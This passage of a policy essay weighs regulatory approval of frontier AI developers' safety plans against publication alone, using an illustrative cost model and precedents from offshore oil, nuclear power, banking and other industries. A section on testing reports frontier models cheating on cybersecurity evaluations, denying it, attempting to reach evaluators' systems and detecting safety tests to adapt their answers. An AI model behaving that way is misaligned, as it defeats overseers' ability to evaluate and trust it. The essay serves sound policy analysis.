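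Later review is also less useful when a decision is hard to reverse. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo and works out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers fairly easily, so the regulator can approve it on limited evidence and review it later, but later review would be of little use for a model with published weights.

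### A simple model of approval

The following model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. It compares approval with publication alone. Suppose a share q of developers' plans is inadequate, and each inadequate plan causes expected harm H unless somebody corrects it. If developers only have to publish their plans, critics and customers get a share e of the bad ones corrected. With approval, the share is s. The regulator also wrongly delays a share f of the sound plans, at a cost of D each, and every review costs c. Approval pays when

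q(s − e)H > (1 − q)fD + c

The left side is the harm that approval prevents beyond what publicity would have prevented. The right side is the loss from delaying sound plans plus the cost of the review.

Suppose a fifth of plans are inadequate (q = 0.2), with H = 1,000, f = 0.3, D = 100 and c = 10. The right side is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 34. The left side is 200 × (s − e), so s must exceed e by more than 0.17. If publicity corrects 35 percent of inadequate plans, approval has to correct more than 52 percent.

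Suppose approval corrects only 50 percent of bad plans. That is still more than publicity corrects, but approval costs 34 and prevents harm worth only 30. Delaying sound plans accounts for 24 of the cost, and the reviews themselves account for the other 10. If the regulator wrongly delayed 15 percent of sound plans instead of 30 percent, the total cost would fall to 22, which is less than the harm prevented.

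| Change to the starting numbers | How far s must exceed e |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.17 |
| Harm is ten times larger | 0.017 |
| Harm and the cost of delay are both ten times larger | 0.125 |
| Half of all plans are inadequate | 0.05 |
| Only 5 percent of plans are inadequate | 0.77 |

If the harm, H, were ten times larger, approval would only have to correct about two more bad plans in every hundred than publicity does to be worth its cost. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on H, which nobody can measure well. People who agree about how good regulators are can still disagree about approval because some expect AI to cause catastrophes and others don't. But if the regulator corrects no more bad plans than publicity does, approval wastes money however large H is.

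Approval would also have to correct more to be worth adding if the lighter duties improved. If compulsory audits raised the share corrected without approval from 35 to 45 percent, approval would have to correct more than 62 percent.

### How often should the regulator look again?

A sound plan can go out of date as models improve or attackers find new methods. Suppose this happens at a constant rate d, and every review brings the plan up to date. The chance that the plan is still current at time t after a review is exp(−dt). Averaging this over the interval T between reviews and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of time for which the plan is out of date:

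1 − (1 − exp(−dT))/(dT)

If d is 0.3 a year, a plan has about a 26 percent chance of going out of date within a year.

| Time between reviews | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|
| Six months | 7% |
| One year | 14% |
| Five years | 48% |

Suppose an out-of-date plan causes expected harm of 1,000 a year and a review still costs 10. Replacing five-yearly reviews with yearly ones prevents harm worth about 346 a year and costs only 8 more a year. Going from yearly to half-yearly reviews prevents another 65 for an extra 10. Going from half-yearly to monthly reviews prevents another 59 but costs an extra 100, so the regulator should review plans much less often than monthly. If reviews also interrupted developers' work, the best interval would be longer.

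The constant rate is probably the least realistic part of this calculation. A plan for frontier AI may stay current for months, then go out of date in a day because a new model has crossed a threshold. A fixed schedule works badly for such sudden changes, so the regulator also needs reviews triggered by events, like those in Tarn's plan. Faster change also makes a given schedule less effective. At a rate of 1 a year, yearly reviews would leave a plan out of date 37 percent of the time.

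### How people respond to approval

The calculations treat the share of bad plans and the regulator's error rates as fixed, but both could change once approval becomes law. Some developers would write better plans because they expected the regulator to reject weak ones. The model would understate the benefit of approval, since this improvement happens before any review. If approval reduced bad plans to 5 percent, the table could also mislead a later government into thinking approval was not worthwhile, although abolishing it might bring the bad plans back.

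Other developers might leave the hard thinking to the regulator. An American drug company executive told Braithwaite that when colleagues could not agree on whether a product was safe, they sometimes let the Food and Drug Administration decide. Braithwaite hoped that companies would feel more responsible if they wrote their own rules, but requiring official approval could make them feel less responsible.

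Regulators also have interests. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that expects others to judge its decisions once the outcomes are known. Such a regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. After a well-publicized accident, a regulator might therefore delay many more sound plans than before. A single regulator can also make the same mistake about every developer. The model adds up the harm from separate plans, but if all of them rely on a safeguard that the regulator has wrongly accepted, they could all fail together.

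Finally, developers would learn what wording reviewers prefer. Suppose approval appears to correct 60 percent of bad plans, above the 52 percent needed in the first example. If a fifth of those corrections changed only the wording, the true figure is 48 percent and approval's costs exceed its benefits. The regulator's records would still show 60 percent, and its staff could discover the difference only by checking what developers did.

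## Has approving companies' plans worked in other industries?

Regulators in other industries have approved companies' management plans for decades, but researchers have rarely been able to measure whether the approval itself improved safety. The best statistical evidence comes from laws that required companies to make plans but not to get them approved. The evidence on approval comes mostly from case histories, which include improvements and some failures.

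### Planning without approval

In the 1990s, 14 American states made manufacturing plants study how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Comparing the amounts alone would have been misleading, because plants in the states with planning laws released less even before the laws took effect. Bennear found that releases fell further at plants that had to plan, and that these plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

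The study relies on release figures that the plants reported themselves. It also measures total releases by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen.

In 2002, the FDA began requiring juice producers to use HACCP, the hazard-planning method that American meat plants also use. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its cost. The paper applies a method called difference-in-differences to illness data from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group that it doesn't, so trends common to both cancel out.

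Planning may not be the only reason for this. The juice rule also required producers to treat their juice to reduce the number of the most resistant harmful microbes by a factor of 100,000. This performance standard might have prevented many of the illnesses without any plan.

Neither the state laws nor the juice rule required a regulator to approve plans in advance, so they are evidence that planning can achieve something without approval. Coglianese and Crum cite both studies in support of management-based regulation for AI, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". The harms in both cases happened often enough to be counted, unlike the worst harms from AI.

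### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump after maintenance. Condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited the platform only weeks before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (quoted in Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting the oil industry.

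On Cullen's advice, the government moved offshore safety to a separate regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and required a safety case for every installation. In it, the company has to show that its safety management system is adequate and that it has reduced the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable. Since November 30, 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation unless HSE has accepted its safety case.

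HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that, by March 1995, the regulator's staff had responded to the first plans with 588 formal notes to companies about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a sample of cases, about 10 percent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45 percent led companies to clarify their arguments, and 45 percent led them to supply more information.

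Some of the improvements were substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. Another owner, which had failed to show that the risks on its rig were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

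If only one objection in ten makes a platform safer, approval may have little direct effect for the paperwork it requires. HSE argued that the indirect effect could be at least as large, because companies that expected close scrutiny fixed problems before submitting their plans. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and the companies that HSE's researchers surveyed could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits so far.

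The deadline also made HSE less demanding. It received 216 safety cases for existing installations by November 1993 and had two years to judge them, but by the end of March 1995 it had accepted only 89. Baily (1996), an HSE official, writes in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that the regulator accepted many cases on the promise of later improvements because time was running out. This may have been better than shutting down much of the North Sea industry, but it meant that some platforms with accepted safety cases were not yet safe enough.

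### Did the safety cases reduce accidents?

HSE compared the risks on 13 installations before and after the work their owners had planned. Expected deaths fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These figures were predictions by the companies and their contractors, and HSE said the safety case rules were unlikely to be the only cause of the reduction.

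In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks of oil and gas, which are often the first step towards a fire or explosion. After allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40 percent over the whole period. The most serious leaks fell much faster, from a yearly average of 19 around 1997 to fewer than 4 around 2011.

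It is hard to say how much of this the regulator achieved. The official leak records described in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* begin in October 1992, a month before the government made the regulations, so researchers can't compare leaks before and after. They have no comparison group either, because the law covered every installation in British waters. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Oil prices rose during much of the period, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effect of time.

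Companies had also begun to act before the law required it. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY*, before Piper Alpha the North Sea had only ten subsea isolation systems, which cut off the flow of fuel underwater. After the disaster, operators assessed their own platforms and installed 57 more for over £250 million. When HSE's researchers asked 21 companies what had shaped their safety management systems, nine credited the regulations and ten mainly credited Cullen's report. That report had recommended the regulations, so some of those ten were probably preparing for a law they knew was coming.

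There are now few serious leaks each year. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), an unvalidated count from the industry's trade association, lists no major leaks in 2024 or 2025, and a fall in significant ones from 27 to 19. However, HSE (2025) told a meeting that some significant gas leaks in 2024 had been given a lower rating because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. JPT's *Offshore Industry Has Come 'Perilously Close to Disaster'* reports that the regulator had already warned against complacency shortly before the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha.

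Inspections suggest that companies' daily practice can still differ considerably from their accepted plans. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) reports that HSE inspectors rated 30 percent of the topics they assessed in 2024 as poor or unacceptable, although nobody died offshore that year. Maintenance and control of work were among the main problems, as they had been on Piper Alpha.

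### Who carries out the periodic review?

Britain's offshore law requires a "thorough review" of each safety case at least every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the company does this review itself, rather than seeking a fresh approval, and sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE can order an extra review if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation. If a company makes a material change, the company needs HSE to accept the parts of the safety case that cover the change.

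The original, stricter rules required companies to resubmit their safety cases every three years. The current system depends more on inspectors noticing problems between reviews. A similar law for AI could therefore require "periodic review" while leaving most of the reviewing to the developer.

Nuclear regulators are generally more involved. In Britain, France and many other countries, the operator of a nuclear plant must compare it with modern standards about every ten years, and the regulator decides what has to improve. After such a review in 2011, the French regulator let the Fessenheim plant's oldest reactor keep running only if the operator strengthened the concrete base beneath it, which it did in 2013. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to calculate how many the reviews have prevented.

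Such reviews can also miss the main danger. Japan had reviews every ten years before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, but they didn't make the operator protect the plant against a tsunami as large as the one that struck it. The regulator also lacked clear legal power to make old plants meet new standards.

### American banks

In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began to review the largest banks' capital plans every year. A capital plan explains how a bank would absorb losses in a severe recession and how much money it wants to pay its shareholders. The Fed could object to a plan if the bank would have too little capital left in such a recession, or if the bank's methods for estimating this were poor. If the Fed objected, the bank could stay open but could not increase its payouts without permission.

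In March 2014, the Fed objected to Citigroup's capital plan even though the bank had enough capital to pass the Fed's numerical stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in an imagined recession. The Fed said Citigroup couldn't reliably predict losses in important parts of its worldwide business. Citigroup had to wait a year to raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent a share to 5 cents. It improved its forecasting and internal controls, and its plan passed in 2015. The American arm of Santander, a Spanish bank, failed three years in a row before it passed in 2017.

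The largest banks' capital rose from 5.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.2 percent in early 2016. New international capital rules and the memory of the crisis contributed to this increase, along with the plans. The changes in how banks made their forecasts are easier to connect to the Fed's objections, because the banks fixed weaknesses that the Fed had named.

The Fed later gave up this power in stages. In 2019 it stopped objecting to most large banks' plans over poor methods, saying that the banks' planning had improved and that ordinary supervision could deal with the remaining problems. Banks had complained for years that the process was secretive and its standards unpredictable. In 2020 the Fed also replaced its objections over the numbers with a formula in which each bank's stress test result helps set how much capital it must hold. A bank that falls short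 faces automatic limits on its payouts.

This was partly a success, because the banks had learned to do something the regulator wanted. But not every bank had learned it, since the Fed had objected to the plan of Deutsche Bank's American arm as recently as 2018. The formula was possible because a bank's capital can be expressed as a number, unlike the risk of a catastrophe from an AI model.

Large banks must also write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how they could go bankrupt without a public bailout or wider financial damage. In April 2016 the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly found that the plans of five of the eight largest American banks were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo.

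The regulators listed the problems and gave the banks until October to fix them. JPMorgan, for instance, set up a new holding company to get money to its important subsidiaries in a crisis. By December, four of the banks had corrected their plans. Wells Fargo had not, so the regulators barred it from setting up foreign banking subsidiaries or buying non-bank businesses until its plan passed the following April.

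Nobody knows whether the corrected plans would work, because none of the eight banks has failed since. Credit Suisse's case is not very encouraging. Swiss authorities had prepared for the bank's orderly resolution, but when it collapsed in March 2023, they decided it was safer to have UBS take it over. Officials may approve a plan and still be unwilling to rely on it in an emergency.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, problems that examiners had told it to fix. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act.

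### Approvals that failed

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, the US agency then in charge of offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters among the animals that a spill might affect, though none of them live in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died four years earlier. According to Hazards, a British campaign magazine, the plan gave disconnected or wrong telephone numbers for emergency contacts.

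After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the presidential commission on the spill found that BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses because it included text copied from government websites about other regions. Several rival companies' plans mentioned walruses too. BP had also claimed that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked roughly 50,000 to 60,000 barrels a day, but skimming ships recovered only about 3 percent of the oil.

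The plan complied only on paper, and the agency approved it without real scrutiny. Checking whether the listed animals lived in the Gulf would have taken a few minutes, and an exercise at sea might have shown that the claim about recovering oil was wrong. The agency also collected revenue from the drilling it regulated, much as Britain's Department of Energy had promoted the industry whose platforms it inspected. But a better response plan could only have reduced the damage from the spill, because it was not meant to prevent a blowout.

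Britain's Nimrod safety case failed in a different way. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's project team had accepted it, and QinetiQ, a defence company, had advised on it as an independent expert.

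Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. He called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". When BAE presented the work as finished, it had left over 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that it was safe.

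Three organizations could have stopped the Nimrod safety case, but none examined it properly. The ministry also owned and operated the aircraft, so there was no separate regulator with a duty to reject the work. The British government created one, the Military Aviation Authority, after Haddon-Cave's review.

The independent regulator in the American chemical security programme couldn't review plans fast enough. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to submit plans for protecting themselves against terrorists. According to an internal memo that leaked in 2011, the department had not yet approved any of them. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to work through about 3,120 plans, because it was reviewing only 30 to 40 a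 month.

The department had too few trained staff, and its review procedures were slow. Congress had also forbidden it to reject a plan just because it left out a particular security measure, which made reviews harder to settle. Plants could keep operating in the meantime, so the delay left the public with weaker security. If plants had needed approval to operate, the same backlog would have shut many of them down.

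The department simplified its reviews and had largely cleared the backlog within about four years, much sooner than the GAO had estimated. In 2014 Congress also created a faster approval process for plants that adopted a standard set of security measures. Only two of nearly 2,500 eligible plants had used it by April 2017, so it can't account for most of the improvement.

### Are safety cases a bad idea?

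Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her main concern was confirmation bias, because someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The Nimrod engineers seem to have done this. She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates".

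Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that Leveson gave no source for this claim and that the published North Sea figures do not support it. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously. He thinks Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed version of the safety case, and paid too little attention to the regulator's role.

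Leveson preferred the approach of the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme, which relies on strict requirements. Wilkinson objected that one organization runs those submarines and they come in only a few classes, whereas oil platforms differ in design and belong to many companies. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because it has few developers but its designs change far faster than those of submarines.

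Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime while working for HSE, so he has an interest in defending it. But he is right that Leveson needed evidence for her claim about accident rates. He also concedes that the opposite claim is hard to prove, because major accidents are rare and many other things affect safety.

Steinzor, a law professor, argued in 2011 that the United States should not copy the British system, partly because of its secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives see the whole safety case, so outsiders can't point out errors in it. A legislature could answer this objection by requiring companies to publish most of an approved plan, although some details of security against terrorists or hackers would have to stay secret.

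Steinzor also objected to how much risk the British system tolerates. The regulator's guidance limits each worker's risk of death to 1 in 1,000 per year, which adds up to about 3 percent over a thirty-year career. However, companies must reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable. Seven of the 13 installations that HSE studied in 1995 exceeded the limit before their planned work. Only one, a platform that normally has nobody on board, would still exceed it afterwards.

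Her figures for what companies must spend are less convincing. She writes that a company need not spend more than about $1.5 million to save a life, but the guidance she quotes generally multiplies the £1 million value of a life by six. British regulators have also come to rely less on such calculations and more on whether a company follows good industry practice.

Steinzor's more troubling example is BP, which had worked under the British system for years and was one of the largest operators in the North Sea, yet made disastrous mistakes in the Gulf of Mexico. If writing safety cases changes a company's culture, the change should have shown up there too. In 1995, 15 of 16 oil companies told HSE's researchers that the British rules improved their operations overseas. The Deepwater Horizon disaster is a good reason to doubt such assurances, but it can't show whether a British regulator would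 have caught the errors, because the rig operated under American rules.

Offshore fatality rates seem to favor the British approach over the American one. OEDigital's *Safety case may be in store for US* quotes William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, as saying that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that of the North Sea. But Britain also had far more inspectors per installation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) put the ratio at about one inspector for every three installations in Britain and one for every 56 in the United States. Comparing the two countries therefore can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of having enough people to check them.

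Steinzor would rather require the best available fail-safe technology, train workers to use it and hold companies strictly liable. The commission instead recommended that the United States adopt an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea" (quoted in Hopkins, *Explaining “Safety Case”*). American regulators had already decided in 2010 to require offshore companies to adopt safety management systems, but without approving the systems in advance. Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that a 2013 directive moved the European Union closer to the British model.

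### What separated success from failure?

The regulators who got results did more than read the plans. HSE's staff asked whether a platform's mooring lines would hold, and the Fed compared banks' forecasts with its own. The officials who approved BP's spill plan do not seem to have checked whether it fit conditions in the Gulf of Mexico. This kind of checking takes time, so the number of plans matters as much as the number of staff. The Fed and the FDIC had living wills from eight of the largest banks to study closely, while the Department of Homeland Security had plans from thousands of chemical plants.

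Approval also worked better when nobody involved had other reasons to want the project to go ahead. In three cases, governments removed such conflicts of interest only after fatal accidents. Britain separated offshore safety regulation from oil promotion after Piper Alpha, and military air safety from the owners of the aircraft after the Nimrod accident. The United States broke up the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon.

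Regulators found it easier to reject plans when rejection did limited damage. The Fed blocked Citigroup from raising its dividend but let the bank stay open. HSE could have shut down an oil platform, but under deadline pressure it accepted many promises instead. A regulator whose only legal power is to stop everything may therefore reject fewer plans than one that can also impose smaller penalties.

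None of the regulators could rely on the initial approval alone. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew about its problems, and Japan's reviews took place on schedule, but the regulators lacked the power or the will to make the companies change. These are a few well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can suggest which features matter but not how much.

Frontier AI has something in common with each of the cases, but no close match:

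| Case | Most like frontier AI | Least like frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic chemicals and juice** | Companies know their own processes better than officials do | The harm is common enough to count |
| **Offshore oil** | Disasters are rare, but smaller incidents give warning | Equipment changes slowly and most victims work on site |
| **Nuclear power** | An accident could harm people far away | Plants run for decades and regulators have long experience |
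| **Large banks** | A few powerful companies with complex, fast-changing businesses | Regulators can measure capital |
| **Gulf oil spill plan** | The plan was for an emergency the company had never faced | It covered only the response, not prevention |
| **Nimrod** | Years without disaster made people overconfident | The government owned the aircraft |
| **Chemical security** | Attackers can adapt to the safeguards | Thousands of sites needed approval |

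Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched for useful comparisons more systematically in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*. They ranked American agencies on features that an AI regulator might need, such as expert staff, risk assessment and a record of fining powerful companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, the Federal Reserve came second, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also near the top. The ranking relies on rough measures, including how often certain words appear in an agency's rules. It doesn't measure whether the agencies' methods worked, and the researchers warn against reading it as an endorsement.

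The bank cases are probably the closest match, because the regulators examined company-wide plans from a small number of firms and made the firms fix specific weaknesses. But those plans have never been tested in the kind of disaster they were written for. The best evidence that planning reduces harm comes from factories and juice producers, which are much less like AI developers.

Britain began keeping detailed records of leaks only a month before it made the safety case regulations, so researchers still can't tell how much difference those regulations made. A government that adopted plan approval for AI could at least avoid this mistake by starting to collect consistent records of smaller incidents, such as models escaping from test environments or users getting around safeguards, some years before approval became compulsory.

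## Can a regulator judge an AI developer's plan?

Before approving a frontier developer's plan, a regulator has to know whether the plan covers the right dangers, whether its tests would detect them, whether its safeguards would hold, and whether staff follow it. Inspectors can check fairly reliably whether staff follow a plan, and testers can measure roughly how hard its safeguards are to break. It is much harder to tell whether a test would detect a dangerous model, and nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete.

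### Does the plan cover the right dangers?

A reviewer can easily compare a plan with the dangers that experts already worry about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control. It is harder to judge whether the plan covers dangers that nobody has listed. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) contrasts AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver, but researchers have long experience of measuring that damage and estimating how likely it is. With frontier AI, people can name some harms but can't estimate how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

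Experts also disagree about the familiar dangers. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined a widely reported claim that chatbots could help students with no scientific training start a pandemic. They found that Wikipedia offered similar pointers, and suggested that controlling laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controlling models.

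The comparison used chatbots from 2023. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards on biology because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would give a novice real help. The method is still useful to a reviewer because, like Hadfield's baseline, it compares what people can do with a model to what they could do without AI.

### Would the tests reveal a dangerous model?

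Tests of what a model can do and tests of how it tends to behave have both become harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute describes one test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

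A model that cheats to get a correct answer looks more skilled than it is, but for a capability threshold, that mistake at least errs on the side of caution. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test is more worrying. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

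A reviewer can partly allow for this. Tests should use realistic data and tools, because inconsistencies can show a model that it is being tested, and the reviewer can compare the results with records of how the model behaved in real use. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehavior. Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers can study a model's internal workings, though in 2024 it was still unclear how much this would reveal about large models. However, frontier models are getting harder to monitor, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

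A regulator has better reason to trust an argument that a model lacks a dangerous skill than an argument that a model has the skill but would never misuse it. This holds only if the testers tried hard to bring the skill out.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Every system that the British institute had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards were improving. The time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

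This is probably the most useful kind of evidence a reviewer can get now. It can show how much expert work an attacker would need to break a safeguard, though not that the safeguard is unbreakable. A regulator can set a minimum for that work, and then has to decide which attackers the plan should stop. Seven hours of expert work might deter a bored teenager, but a well-funded terrorist group could put in far more.

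### Do staff follow the plan?

Ordinary inspection methods work best for checking whether a developer follows its plan. If a plan says that a separate team must approve each release, an inspector can read the approvals, check their dates and interview the team. But the records have to exist, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may never have written down the details of some internal tests.

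Inspectors also need training. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to record a major violation. A randomized trial found that more training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. During its first few reviews, an AI regulator might likewise have two teams examine the same developer separately and compare their findings.

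### Why the sceptics doubt that approval is feasible

Guha and colleagues, who include lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examined four ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether each was technically feasible and whether a real institution could run it, and found serious problems with all four. A disclosure law may demand information that nobody can collect, and officials need expertise to verify what they receive. A registration law needs a criterion for who must register, and that criterion may not match the risk. Audits need agreed standards, which are mostly missing.

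The article argues that licensing is especially hard because the regulator needs criteria in advance, and general-purpose models have too many uses to be checked with a simple test like a car crash test. If the law also requires a new licence for too many updates, it discourages useful fixes. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article, estimates that setting up the agency and standards for licensing would take "months, if not years".

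That may be optimistic. Guha and colleagues point out that American agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986, and only began taking all ten fingerprints at every visa office and US airport in 2008. New York City's law on auditing hiring software moved faster, but the city twice delayed enforcement because so many people commented or asked what the audits had to cover.

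Updates are less of a problem for plan approval, because an approved plan can state in advance which changes need consent, but the lack of standards is just as serious. Guha and colleagues' findings favor disclosure over approval less clearly than opponents of licensing might hope, because a regulator that can't judge a plan submitted for approval can't judge it after publication either. The better argument for disclosure is that officials' mistakes do less harm, since a wrong opinion about a published plan doesn't stop a release.

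### What the FDA has that an AI regulator lacks

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more thoroughly because they need permission, and the regulator can decide because it has the tests. They list the conditions that make this work for drugs:

- The product is a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval.
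- The regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and can see that they are running trials.
- Trials produce enough cases to estimate the risk of known harms.
- Doctors, hospitals and insurers help to keep unapproved products off the market.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks. A laboratory can keep a new model secret more easily than a drug company can hide a clinical trial, although large training runs need so much computing power that data center operators might notice them. Carpenter and Ezell see the two main obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

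Even the FDA has trouble making companies test their drugs after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The manufacturers had made 85 commitments to do further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. A regulator that approves an AI developer's plan in return for promised research should therefore set a date when the approval expires.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA is most powerful just before a drug goes on sale, when the company most wants its consent, and much weaker afterwards. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the harms of a general-purpose model in advance. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle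 risks to the whole system. The Federal Reserve's review of banks' plans is an example, so this criticism is a stronger objection to licensing models the way drugs are licensed than to approving a company's plan.

American courts could also limit a regulator's judgment. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress required an "adequate" plan without saying who decides what that means, a developer could ask a judge to decide. The AI Now Institute recommends that a law creating an AI agency expressly give the agency the power to interpret such terms.

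### How much does the regulator need to know?

Supporters of approval can reply that the burden of proof is on the developer. The regulator only has to find a gap in the developer's argument and ask the developer to fill it, much as a journal's referee can reject a paper without repeating the experiment. This greatly reduces the work, but officials still need expertise, because someone who can't follow a technical argument won't see the gap. An official who feels unqualified might also refuse everything, or accept whatever sounds most impressive.

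An AI regulator might begin by approving only the parts of a plan it can check well, such as the isolation of test networks, protection against theft, and resistance to jailbreaks. Congress gave the FDA its present powers in stages. A 1906 law let the government act against drugs already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that drugs worked only from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell use this history to argue that regulators could learn from lighter AI rules how to run stricter ones. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval for frontier AI but likewise recommends several preparatory steps first.

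The FDA also shows how a regulator can act on incomplete knowledge. Patients care about survival, but the agency often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, which trials can show sooner. A capability threshold is a similar early substitute, since testers can measure how much a model helps someone develop a pathogen without waiting for a pandemic. Doctors can later check whether patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, but nobody can check a catastrophe threshold that way, so it should include a generous safety margin.

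Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly has a drawback. The drug laws grew stricter partly in response to crises, but recovery from the worst AI accident might be impossible.

A regulator also needs less knowledge to review a process than to certify a model. Guha and colleagues mention SOC 2, a cybersecurity certification that checks whether a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them, without requiring particular technical standards. They think this approach could adapt to new technology far better than fixed standards. But a company could follow its process perfectly and still run a bad test. A process reviewer would catch a developer that skipped its biology test, but might pass one that ran the test every month without noticing that the model recognized it as a test. Someone with technical skill therefore still has to examine the most important tests.

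### Do governments have the people?

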